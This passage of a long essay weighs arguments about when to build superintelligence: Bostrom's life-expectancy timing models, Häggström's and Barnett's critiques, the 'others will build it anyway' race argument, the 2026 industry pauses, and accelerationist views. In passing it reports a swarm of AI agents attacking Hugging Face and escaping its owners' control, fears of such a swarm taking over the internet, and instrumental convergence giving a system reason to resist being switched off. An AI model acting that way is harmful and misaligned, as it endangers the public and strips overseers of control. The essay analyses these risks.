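| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits in the table are for intermediate rates of risk reduction. When the risk barely falls, people die during the wait and launching becomes little safer, and when it falls very fast, a short wait is enough. With a 5% yearly reduction, the best choice is to launch after about nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in three. Average remaining life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

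Bostrom adds complications one at a time. If people care less about years in the distant future, a very long life is worth somewhat less to them, and it makes sense to wait longer. A better quality of life after success usually favors launching sooner. This effect has a limit, because once the future looks good enough, the main concern is surviving until it arrives. Assuming that people are averse to risk makes his recommendations somewhat more cautious.

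The most important complication is that the pace of safety research changes over time. Until somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Bostrom doesn't separate sharply from superintelligence, researchers must study weaker systems and hope the lessons carry over. Once they have the real system, they can probe it under controlled conditions, increase its abilities gradually and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years. After that, only fundamental research would help. Under these assumptions, the best pause between building AGI and deploying it is usually a few months to a few years.

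Time spent after AGI exists then improves safety more than the same time spent beforehand, so it can make sense to develop AGI quickly to reach that later period sooner. Bostrom summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best result comes from launching after 1.3 years.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Developers test it each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its actual chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, so these tests are good at detecting very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom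 points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The strategy requires a company to stop just when it has the most valuable technology in history and its rivals are close behind. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. Speeding up the first stage could shorten those leads further if it intensified the race.

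Bostrom warns that longer pauses imposed by governments could push research into military programs or less cooperative countries, or let computing power build up until progress resumes explosively. A strict international ban could also become permanent. The people who decide when to end it would rarely be very old or very sick, so they might always find a reason to wait a little longer. For these and other reasons, he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

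### What ten years of waiting would cost

An example with illustrative figures shows how much depends on the assumed death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If launching superintelligence now carried a 20% risk of extinction, then on average 80% of the people now alive would live to see the benefits.

If everyone waits ten years, about 7% of them will die in the meantime. The result depends on how much safer the launch becomes:

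| Choice | Alive at launch | Risk of extinction | Expected share who reach the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Wait ten years, much safer | 93% | 10% | 83% |
| Wait ten years, slightly safer | 93% | 15% | 79% |

Waiting a decade is worthwhile for people now alive if it reduces the risk of extinction to below about 13.7%. Slightly more of them would die during the wait than in this calculation, because their death rate would rise as they aged.

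Under Bostrom's basic timing model, even the safer delay wouldn't be worthwhile. The model assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate. People have about 40 years left on average, and most of their deaths are decades away. But the model applies the same rate every year, so it puts too many deaths in the next few years, with 22% of people dying within a decade. At that rate, a ten-year delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it eliminated the 20% risk.

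Using the actual death rate changes the best launch date considerably. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula with his own death rate favors launching at once, because any risk below 32% is low enough. With the actual rate (m₀ = 0.76%), the risk has to fall to about 12% first, which takes around ten years, or somewhat less after accounting for the aging of the population. Bostrom's later models depend less on this number. In the version with a burst of safety progress, lowering the death rate before launch to 1/1,400 made the best pause longer, but not dramatically. That version also discounts future years by 3% annually, which matters more than the death rate.

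Individuals differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has roughly the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. For her, m₀ equals m₁ and P* is zero, so she gains by waiting as long as she stays young and the technology keeps getting safer. If safety work reduced the risk by 5% a year, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying this year would want to launch once the risk fell to 53%.

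Bostrom recognizes this conflict. He concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favors speed. He considers the opposing idea that nobody gains much from living beyond about 70, which would be a reason to spare the young a gamble they don't need. He rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

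### What people want besides more years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people care about more than how long and how well they live. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to find the question crazy, and certainly not to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of Bostrom could say that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism, and he rejects paternalism that risks killing everybody. He also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

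His claim about the average person is a guess. People routinely accept small risks of death for much smaller rewards, and someone with a terminal illness might answer very differently from someone in good health. But it is up to Bostrom to show that people want the trade he models, and he can't do that with his life-expectancy figures.

Bostrom does discuss concern for other people. He thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. This argument works for decisions about who reaches the benefits in time, but less well for extinction. A parent who would accept a high risk of dying herself may still want her children to survive her. They would if she died during an ordinary operation, but not if superintelligence killed everyone.

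Readers raised a related objection in the online discussion of the paper. Many people now alive want humanity to continue after they are gone, and a model that counts only their own years of life leaves that wish out. Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible ethical view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He added that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, since they spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now, and care relatively little about foreigners. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and pointed out that governments plan how to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years.

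Bostrom is right that a philosopher may study one moral view at a time. But readers can easily forget that he is considering only the person-affecting view, because he states the comparison with surgery as a general truth and gives the restriction in a separate sentence. Häggström accuses him of setting up a way to deny responsibility. If anyone objects to the reckless conclusion, Bostrom can say that it follows only from the person-affecting view, while he has left the analysis that might contradict it for a future paper. Häggström thinks Bostrom should be held responsible for choosing to publish this half first.

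Bostrom's comparison also depends on there being no safer way to extend life. If, as Amodei forecasts, AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, then human biologists would make the same discoveries without it, only later. Many of today's children could still be alive by then, so they might get the same treatments without superintelligence.

Bostrom agrees that progress against aging would change the timing. If we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long anyway. He models many rates of safety progress in detail but doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In reply to critics, he said that longevity research has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Some critics wanted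 him to consider cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thought current methods might already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up.

Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up trying to automate work, doubts that safer, specialized tools would be enough. In the discussion below *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have made MRI machines widespread, because they also depended on other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. He expects that curing cancer or reversing aging will likewise take faster growth across the economy. He thinks general-purpose AI could provide that growth, and that its usefulness can't be separated from its danger. If he is right, people can't have most of the medical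 benefits without much of the risk. His example shows that medicine depends on other industries, but not that those industries need an AI powerful enough to take over the world.

### Counting future generations

The impersonal view can reverse the result. Bostrom himself made the best-known case for it in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". As Barnett summarizes the argument, faster technological progress might save billions of lives, but a civilization that spread through space could eventually support far more than 10²³ lives. Even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would therefore be worth more than reaching the benefits sooner.

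Counting future generations can change the conclusion even if their numbers are not astronomical. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by just one percentage point. Among people now alive, the delay saves 82 million in expectation, but about 620 million die during it, so the person-affecting view favors launching now. The impersonal view also counts the one-point greater chance that future generations will exist. If every life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when those generations would contain more than about 54 billion people. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in a little over 400 years.

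A similar change to Bostrom's timing formula shows how far apart the two views are. For humanity as a whole, the danger in waiting is that something else might wipe out the species in the meantime, and individual deaths hardly count. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces the AI risk by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 2%. Starting from 50%, the wait would be roughly 64 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's version, and most people now alive would die before it ended.

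Delay has this advantage only if it lowers the risk. If superintelligence would be just as dangerous in 64 years, the impersonal view gives no reason to wait. Other threats to the species would then be a reason to go ahead sooner, and Bostrom expects some of those threats to grow.

People can take a position between the two views. Suppose people alive today would give up 10% of their expected lifespan for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that would be about 77 of their 774 expected years. They could then wait almost 22 years instead of nine. Even this modest concern for the future would halve the risk at launch from 32% to 16%, though 16% is still very high.

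Barnett rejects the argument from future generations altogether. He says that nobody would accept devastating harm in housing policy or war because of calculations about the next billion years, since experts struggle to forecast even a few decades ahead. He adds that AI systems might build their own civilization after human extinction, so the universe wouldn't necessarily be left empty. Even if delaying AI kept humans in control for longer, he argues, supporters of delay would have to show that it permanently changed the distant future instead of postponing a world run by machines.

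Barnett overlooks how unusual extinction is in his comparison with housing policy. The effects of a housing law may fade or reverse within a century, but if humanity dies out it will have no descendants, and we can know that without forecasting the next billion years. He has a stronger point when he asks whether delay would prevent the disaster or only postpone it. If unaligned superintelligence is coming in any case, delaying it by a decade gives humanity little more than ten extra years.

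The person-affecting view is harder to defend when each generation applies it in turn. On this view, avoiding a one-year delay is worth an extinction risk of up to about 0.76%, the share of people now alive who would die during that year. A society that accepted that risk every year for a century would have a 53% chance of wiping itself out. Each year's decision would seem reasonable to the people making it, but few of them would choose the whole series for their descendants.

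### Who in the industry accepts the argument

Among people who develop AI, Barnett comes closest to Bostrom's position. He justifies faster development mainly by the benefits he expects for billions of people alive today, such as faster medical progress and greater prosperity. He argues that any AI able to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to help enormously. A system that could design molecular machines to destroy humanity could also use such machines to cure aging. This shows that a dangerous AI could do great good, but not whether it would help people or kill them.

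He says that delaying AI by one year would be worth it if that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that delaying it by ten years to cut the risk by one point would not. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die of disease and aging during those ten years. That estimate is too high, since about 170,000 people die each day from all causes, or about 620 million in ten years. Both of his conclusions still hold with the lower figure.

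Barnett, however, thinks the risk of extinction is very low, so he is not accepting a large risk in exchange for the benefits. He also thinks delay would hardly reduce the risk, because planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer as people used them and fixed what went wrong. That method works only if people survive the first serious failure and can learn from it. When Bostrom's paper appeared, Barnett praised it and said he would go even further in putting living people first, but he acknowledged that his own case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

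No head of a leading AI company appears to have publicly endorsed Bostrom's calculation. The co-founder in Tristan Harris's story would fit, but nobody has confirmed the story. Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei, whom he considers more driven by glory and ambition than by money. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes many ways AI could go terribly wrong but, according to Häggström, still insists that pushing ahead is the only option.

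## The view that a careful developer should build it because others will

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei gave a reason for building AI that doesn't depend on the size of its benefits: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He argues that the method is too simple to suppress, because powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he thinks authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade them to give up something so valuable to their economies and armies. He therefore called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The most he hoped for was to deny autocracies advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies could use part of their lead to build more carefully.

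In 2019, Sam Altman made the broader claim that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström, who quotes the remark, sees a similarity to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer believed that scientists find deep things because it is possible to find them.

Even if Altman is right, a careful person has reason to join in only if they also believe that taking part makes the outcome safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he founded Anthropic in the belief that it could lower the overall risk from AI by building carefully, publishing its safety methods and setting an example. Coxon described similar reasoning among his former colleagues. This reasoning is called the counterfactual argument because it compares the actual world with one in which the careful developer stayed out.

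### Comparing two risky worlds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that rivals' AI carries a 30% risk of extinction and a careful developer's AI carries 15%. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has a 30% chance of being first, the total risk is

0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 30% = 25.5%.

If the careful developer joins, it lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points. But one more competitor may make everybody hurry, and hurried companies skip precautions. If the extra racing adds more than 4.5 points, joining makes extinction more likely overall, even though the developer meant to prevent it.

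Let s be the developer's chance of being first, r the risk from rivals' AI and c the risk from its own. Joining helps only if the extra racing adds less than s × (r − c). With rivals' risk fixed at 30%, the margin changes like this:

| Chance of being first | Careful developer's risk | Total risk before extra racing | Extra racing that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 25.5% | 4.5 points |
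| 60% | 15% | 21% | 9 points |
| 10% | 15% | 28.5% | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 25% | 28.5% | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | None |

Someone can accept this argument and still think the gamble is terrible. A person who shared Aaronson's limit of 2% would want to stop every company, but if she can't, she has to choose between risks of 25.5% and 30%.

The blogger Scott Alexander holds roughly this position. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment. He defends careful companies staying in the race only if attempts at both pauses fail.

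Amodei fits this view less neatly, because he would have a reason to build AI even if nobody else were trying. In Part 2 he says that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also thinks a pause would be undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits.

### Would others build it nearly as fast?

"Inevitable" can mean that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, or that somebody will build it at almost the same time whatever any one company does. The counterfactual argument depends on the second claim. Altman's remark supports only the first, and only weakly, since scientists have been able to attempt human cloning for decades without a confirmed case. But cloning a person has little commercial or military value, while Amodei's argument rests on the enormous value of AI, which makes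 it much harder to give up.

It is uncertain how much one company's withdrawal would delay AI, but Amodei writes in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If he is right, a delay of even a few months would be more useful now than when he founded Anthropic.

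The number of companies at the frontier also matters. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged after the September essay that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. If one of two leading companies leaves, the other loses most of its competitive pressure, so "nearly as fast" is less plausible than it would be with ten equal companies.

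The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, draws the opposite conclusion from the leaders' advantage. Precautions such as closer monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders stopped, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up and take greater risks. Decker believes AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, so he sees less to gain from stopping now than Alexander's critics do. Barnett's start-up, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

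Amodei's point about authoritarian states is harder to test. Häggström replies that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world. That is probably true, but they might continue because they think the risk is low, as Jensen Huang does. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the United States has a large enough lead, and enough other ways of restraining China, that it can take reasonable precautions. He thinks Amodei now agrees with much of this but suspects that Amodei underestimates the lead.

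The forecast is also somewhat circular. Each company expects its rivals to continue, and the rivals continue partly because they expect the same of it. Every company can be right about the others even though together they create the situation they predict.

### Is the careful developer safer?

Several AI companies were founded on the belief that the existing ones were not careful enough. In Häggström's summary, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI grew out of similar ideals and distrust of DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and later of Musk's xAI.

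Each group of founders could have worked through the example above and concluded that the world needed one more laboratory. Suppose three companies in turn each expect to lower the risk by 4.5 points through greater care and raise it by 2 points through extra racing. By its own estimate, each company makes the world safer. But if none of them is more careful than the existing companies, their extra racing raises the risk from 30% to 36%.

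The example also favors the newcomer by treating all rivals as equally dangerous. A careful company may take first place mainly from the next most careful one. If that company's AI carried an 18% risk instead of 30%, a 30% chance of displacing it would lower the total risk by only 0.9 percentage points. A careful company also hires people who care about safety, and some of them would otherwise have worked to make its rivals safer.

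Both sides can cite Anthropic's record. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In September he also acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though he called Anthropic's less severe. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that c could be high even at the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

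Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did. He considers Anthropic's record mixed, because it has made some sacrifices for safety and failed to make others. Neither he nor Amodei estimates how much safer Anthropic is than OpenAI or Google, which is the most important quantity in the argument, so readers have to take it on trust.

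### Does its influence outweigh the racing?

Amodei says his strategy is a "Race to the Top" rather than a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In such a race, a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and market forces push its rivals to copy them. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

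This influence can change the calculation considerably. If it lowered rivals' risk from 30% to 27%, the total in the example would fall from 25.5% to 23.4%, and joining would help as long as the extra racing added less than 6.6 points. In one clear example of this influence, Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and within days Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

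However, a developer can copy a rival's promise without keeping it. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have given evaluators some access, but not the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks even the industry's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires. If he is right, rivals that matched Anthropic's standard would still be heading for disaster.

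Amodei concedes a "real tension" in the strategy. Being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence, but it also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a company still has some influence from behind. A careful company could therefore stay near the front without trying to lead, an option the original example leaves out. If it never finished first but still lowered its rivals' risk to 27%, the total risk would be 27%, compared with 23.4% for a company that had the same influence and competed to win. Competing to win would be worthwhile only if the added racing raised the risk by less than 3.6 points. A follower would probably have less influence than a leader, which would widen that margin, but Anthropic's case for being in the race does not automatically justify trying to win.

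### Staying in the race or stopping alone

In autumn 2026, these questions led to a public argument about whether safety-minded companies should stop on their own. Alexander opposed a strategy called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, people who think their company is building something that might kill everyone leave, or the company itself stops, and they warn the public and governments. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that anyone who wants to keep building such a thing needs a very good reason. He also noted that he and Alexander both favor a global pause, so they disagree less in practice than it seems.

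Alexander wants to preserve what he calls Plan C in case a universal pause proves impossible. As Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the companies most concerned with alignment build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Like Bostrom's late pause, the plan depends on companies stopping just when they are closest to winning, and Alexander accepts that they may not stop.

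Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees almost no practical difference between Plan C and openly trying to dominate the world with AI. In both cases, people decide that they are the good side and should therefore get the dangerous technology first. He prefers a principle that Alexander used to defend, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because every lab can regard itself as the careful one, and judging by how they were founded, most of them have.

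In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He would also like to see every nuclear weapon gone, but wouldn't want one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government and a second group raises its own army to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeated the cartels, should reward the second army or arrest it too.

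The comparisons differ in whether anyone can stop both sides. Pace's government can arrest the second army, but Ukraine has no such authority to appeal to. Alexander would want governments to halt all the laboratories if they could, so Pace's story does little to undermine his position. The comparison with Ukraine is also incomplete, because a Ukrainian victory would not carry a 15% chance of killing everyone on Earth. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, since a country that keeps them for protection also risks starting a war by accident.

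### Four explanations and a prisoner's dilemma

Häggström doubts that concern about rivals fully explains what the companies do. He rules out ignorance of the danger, because their leaders have often spoken about it, and suggests four other explanations. Companies may think that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't. They may believe that humanity needs them to be the ones who build it first. Some have a macho confidence that they will solve alignment in time. They also respond to short-term commercial incentives. He believes all four contribute, but stresses that explaining the companies' behavior does not excuse it.

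In his view, developers who build it because others will anyway, and because they have commercial incentives to, are behaving antisocially, like a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players can cooperate (here, hold back) or defect (race). Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

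A company that cared only about human survival would instead be in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% if everyone holds back, 15% if only the careful developer races, 30% if only its rivals race, and 27% if they all race. The careful developer should then race if its rivals race, since 27% is lower than 30%, and hold back if they hold back, since 5% is lower than 15%.

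Now suppose that the company's leaders would accept more than 10 extra percentage points of risk for the money and glory of being first. They will race even if everyone else stops, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei describes the temptation in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls AI a "glittering prize" worth trillions of dollars a year and says this makes AI very hard for civilization to restrain.

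People who sincerely hold the counterfactual argument should therefore be willing to slow down when their rivals do, at least if they think the whole gamble is bad. The companies' actions in 2026 give some evidence of whether they are willing to do so.

### What developers did in 2026

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. It dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This follows from the counterfactual argument, which gives a company little reason to stop if less careful rivals would overtake it. But a company that only wanted to avoid losing to its rivals would have made the same change. A month earlier, Amodei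 had complained in a footnote to his essay that such voluntary rules easily become too rigid and draw lines that look silly in retrospect.

The employees' letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier*, did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. By Mowshowitz's account, most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and object only to much faster progress.

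The first pauses followed accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after further incidents and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Neither company waited for a rival to agree, so companies can stop alone, at least for a few weeks, when their own systems misbehave. But both paused to repair their systems and did not drop out of the race.

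In a September essay, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that, he feared, a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own.

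Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. But a company could still use a withheld model to build the next one, which was the first of Amodei's concerns.

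Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Even companies willing to slow down could violate antitrust law by agreeing with competitors to limit their products. Amodei has asked governments for limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

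Two months after his call to slow down, the leading companies were still releasing stronger models. By 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had released two new models (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). OpenAI took one modest step toward coordination that month. It published a measure of how its models had improved during the first stage of training and proposed that the industry use it to pace development (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). Companies would need a measure like this to check whether a rival had slowed down.

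On 30 November Amodei announced the most substantial steps so far. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and safety work wasn't ready. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The number of problems suggests that the delay was useful, but also that Anthropic had been building frontier models on systems with serious gaps. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continued (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*,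 2026).

Unlike the summer pauses, this delay was not a response to an accident, and rivals had not promised to match it. It therefore counts against the idea that Anthropic would never delay without a guarantee from rivals. The financial cost may have been small, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons.

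Under Amodei's other, more limited new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if runaway self-improvement took six more generations of models, the 14-day waits would give humanity 84 extra days. He criticizes Amodei for making the longer wait depend on guarantees from OpenAI and other competitors, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome.

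Häggström's principle is decisive only if one developer stopping alone would delay the disaster, and proponents of the counterfactual argument deny that it would. Anthropic is offering 14 days by itself and 90 if everyone must comply, which fits that argument. A company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little could equally make the same offer. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to offer Anthropic a long pause that bound its competitors and that outsiders could verify. By early December nobody had made such an offer to Anthropic or to any other leading developer.

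Alexander has asked Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, and Mowshowitz repeats the request. Amodei's answer could reveal something about his own position even if no such pause is agreed. In Part 2 he opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that included everyone would remove only the first of these objections.

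## Accelerationists who doubt the danger or accept human replacement

Accelerationists would reject even the universal pause that Alexander asked Amodei about, though for different reasons. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks AI will never turn on people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial, error and reward), thinks machines will eventually take over from humans and that humans should be proud of them.

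An accelerationist who thinks the danger is imaginary sees no risk to accept, while one who is content with machine successors might accept a very large risk. Outsiders often group the two together, partly because they share opponents. In March 2023 Andreessen joined an online discussion with two founding writers of e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", who used the names Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Jezos recalled that their circle had bonded over mocking AI safety and people who "seek to control our lives", according to diyhpl.us' transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

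### Andreessen's toaster

In June 2023 Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of a16z, the investment firm he co-founded. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them that way, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific because the people who hold it offer no testable hypothesis. Since he sees no such danger to weigh against the benefits, he considers developing and spreading AI a "moral obligation".

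That October, he went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). Another writer in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives AI might end. Some people do want a slowdown that broad. The global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would probably delay some medical uses too.

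Andreessen's charge of murder equates failing to save someone with killing them. By that standard, speeding up a technology that later kills people is also murder, so the charge works only if AI is safe. Even if AI could prevent every death, less than 1% of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay, as calculated earlier. Andreessen therefore has to show that waiting a year would reduce the risk of extinction by less than that.

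His comparison with a toaster doesn't show this. The argument for danger that Häggström sets out doesn't require a machine to be alive or to hate anyone. A chess program isn't alive, but it will take an opponent's queen if that helps it win. The swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was only math and code, and for a few days its owners did not control it. The attack doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cited in September, concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

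Andreessen has a point about testing, since nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. But his claim that people control AI is easier to test, and the incidents of 2026 count against it. His firm, a16z, had not softened its position by January 2026, six months before the attack. That month it re-released a conversation about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary that still presents fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced.

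In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sarcastically praised Andreessen's "absolute certainty in his own ideas" and his ability to cite 56 allies and nobody who disagreed.

### LeCun and other skeptics

Yann LeCun, who now runs the start-up AMI Labs, has a more technical argument for doubt, that superintelligent machines would have no desire for self-preservation. In the mid-2010s he and other Facebook researchers joined Mark Zuckerberg at a dinner to talk Musk out of his fears. They told him that neural networks were a long way from superintelligence, that DeepMind's systems could maximize their scores in games like Pong but were useless for anything else, and that people could shut them down as easily as they could turn off a car. Musk replied that AI was improving so quickly that it might become dangerous before anyone noticed.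 Lovely quotes this account from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* in *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*.

The researchers were right about the systems of the time, but AI can now do far more than play Pong. LeCun's point about self-preservation remains more plausible. A machine need not fear death, and engineers may be able to build systems that let people switch them off. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, which would give a capable system a reason to stay switched on to pursue its goals, even if it feels nothing. We don't know how strongly real systems would act on that reason, so an estimate as low as LeCun's is hard to support.

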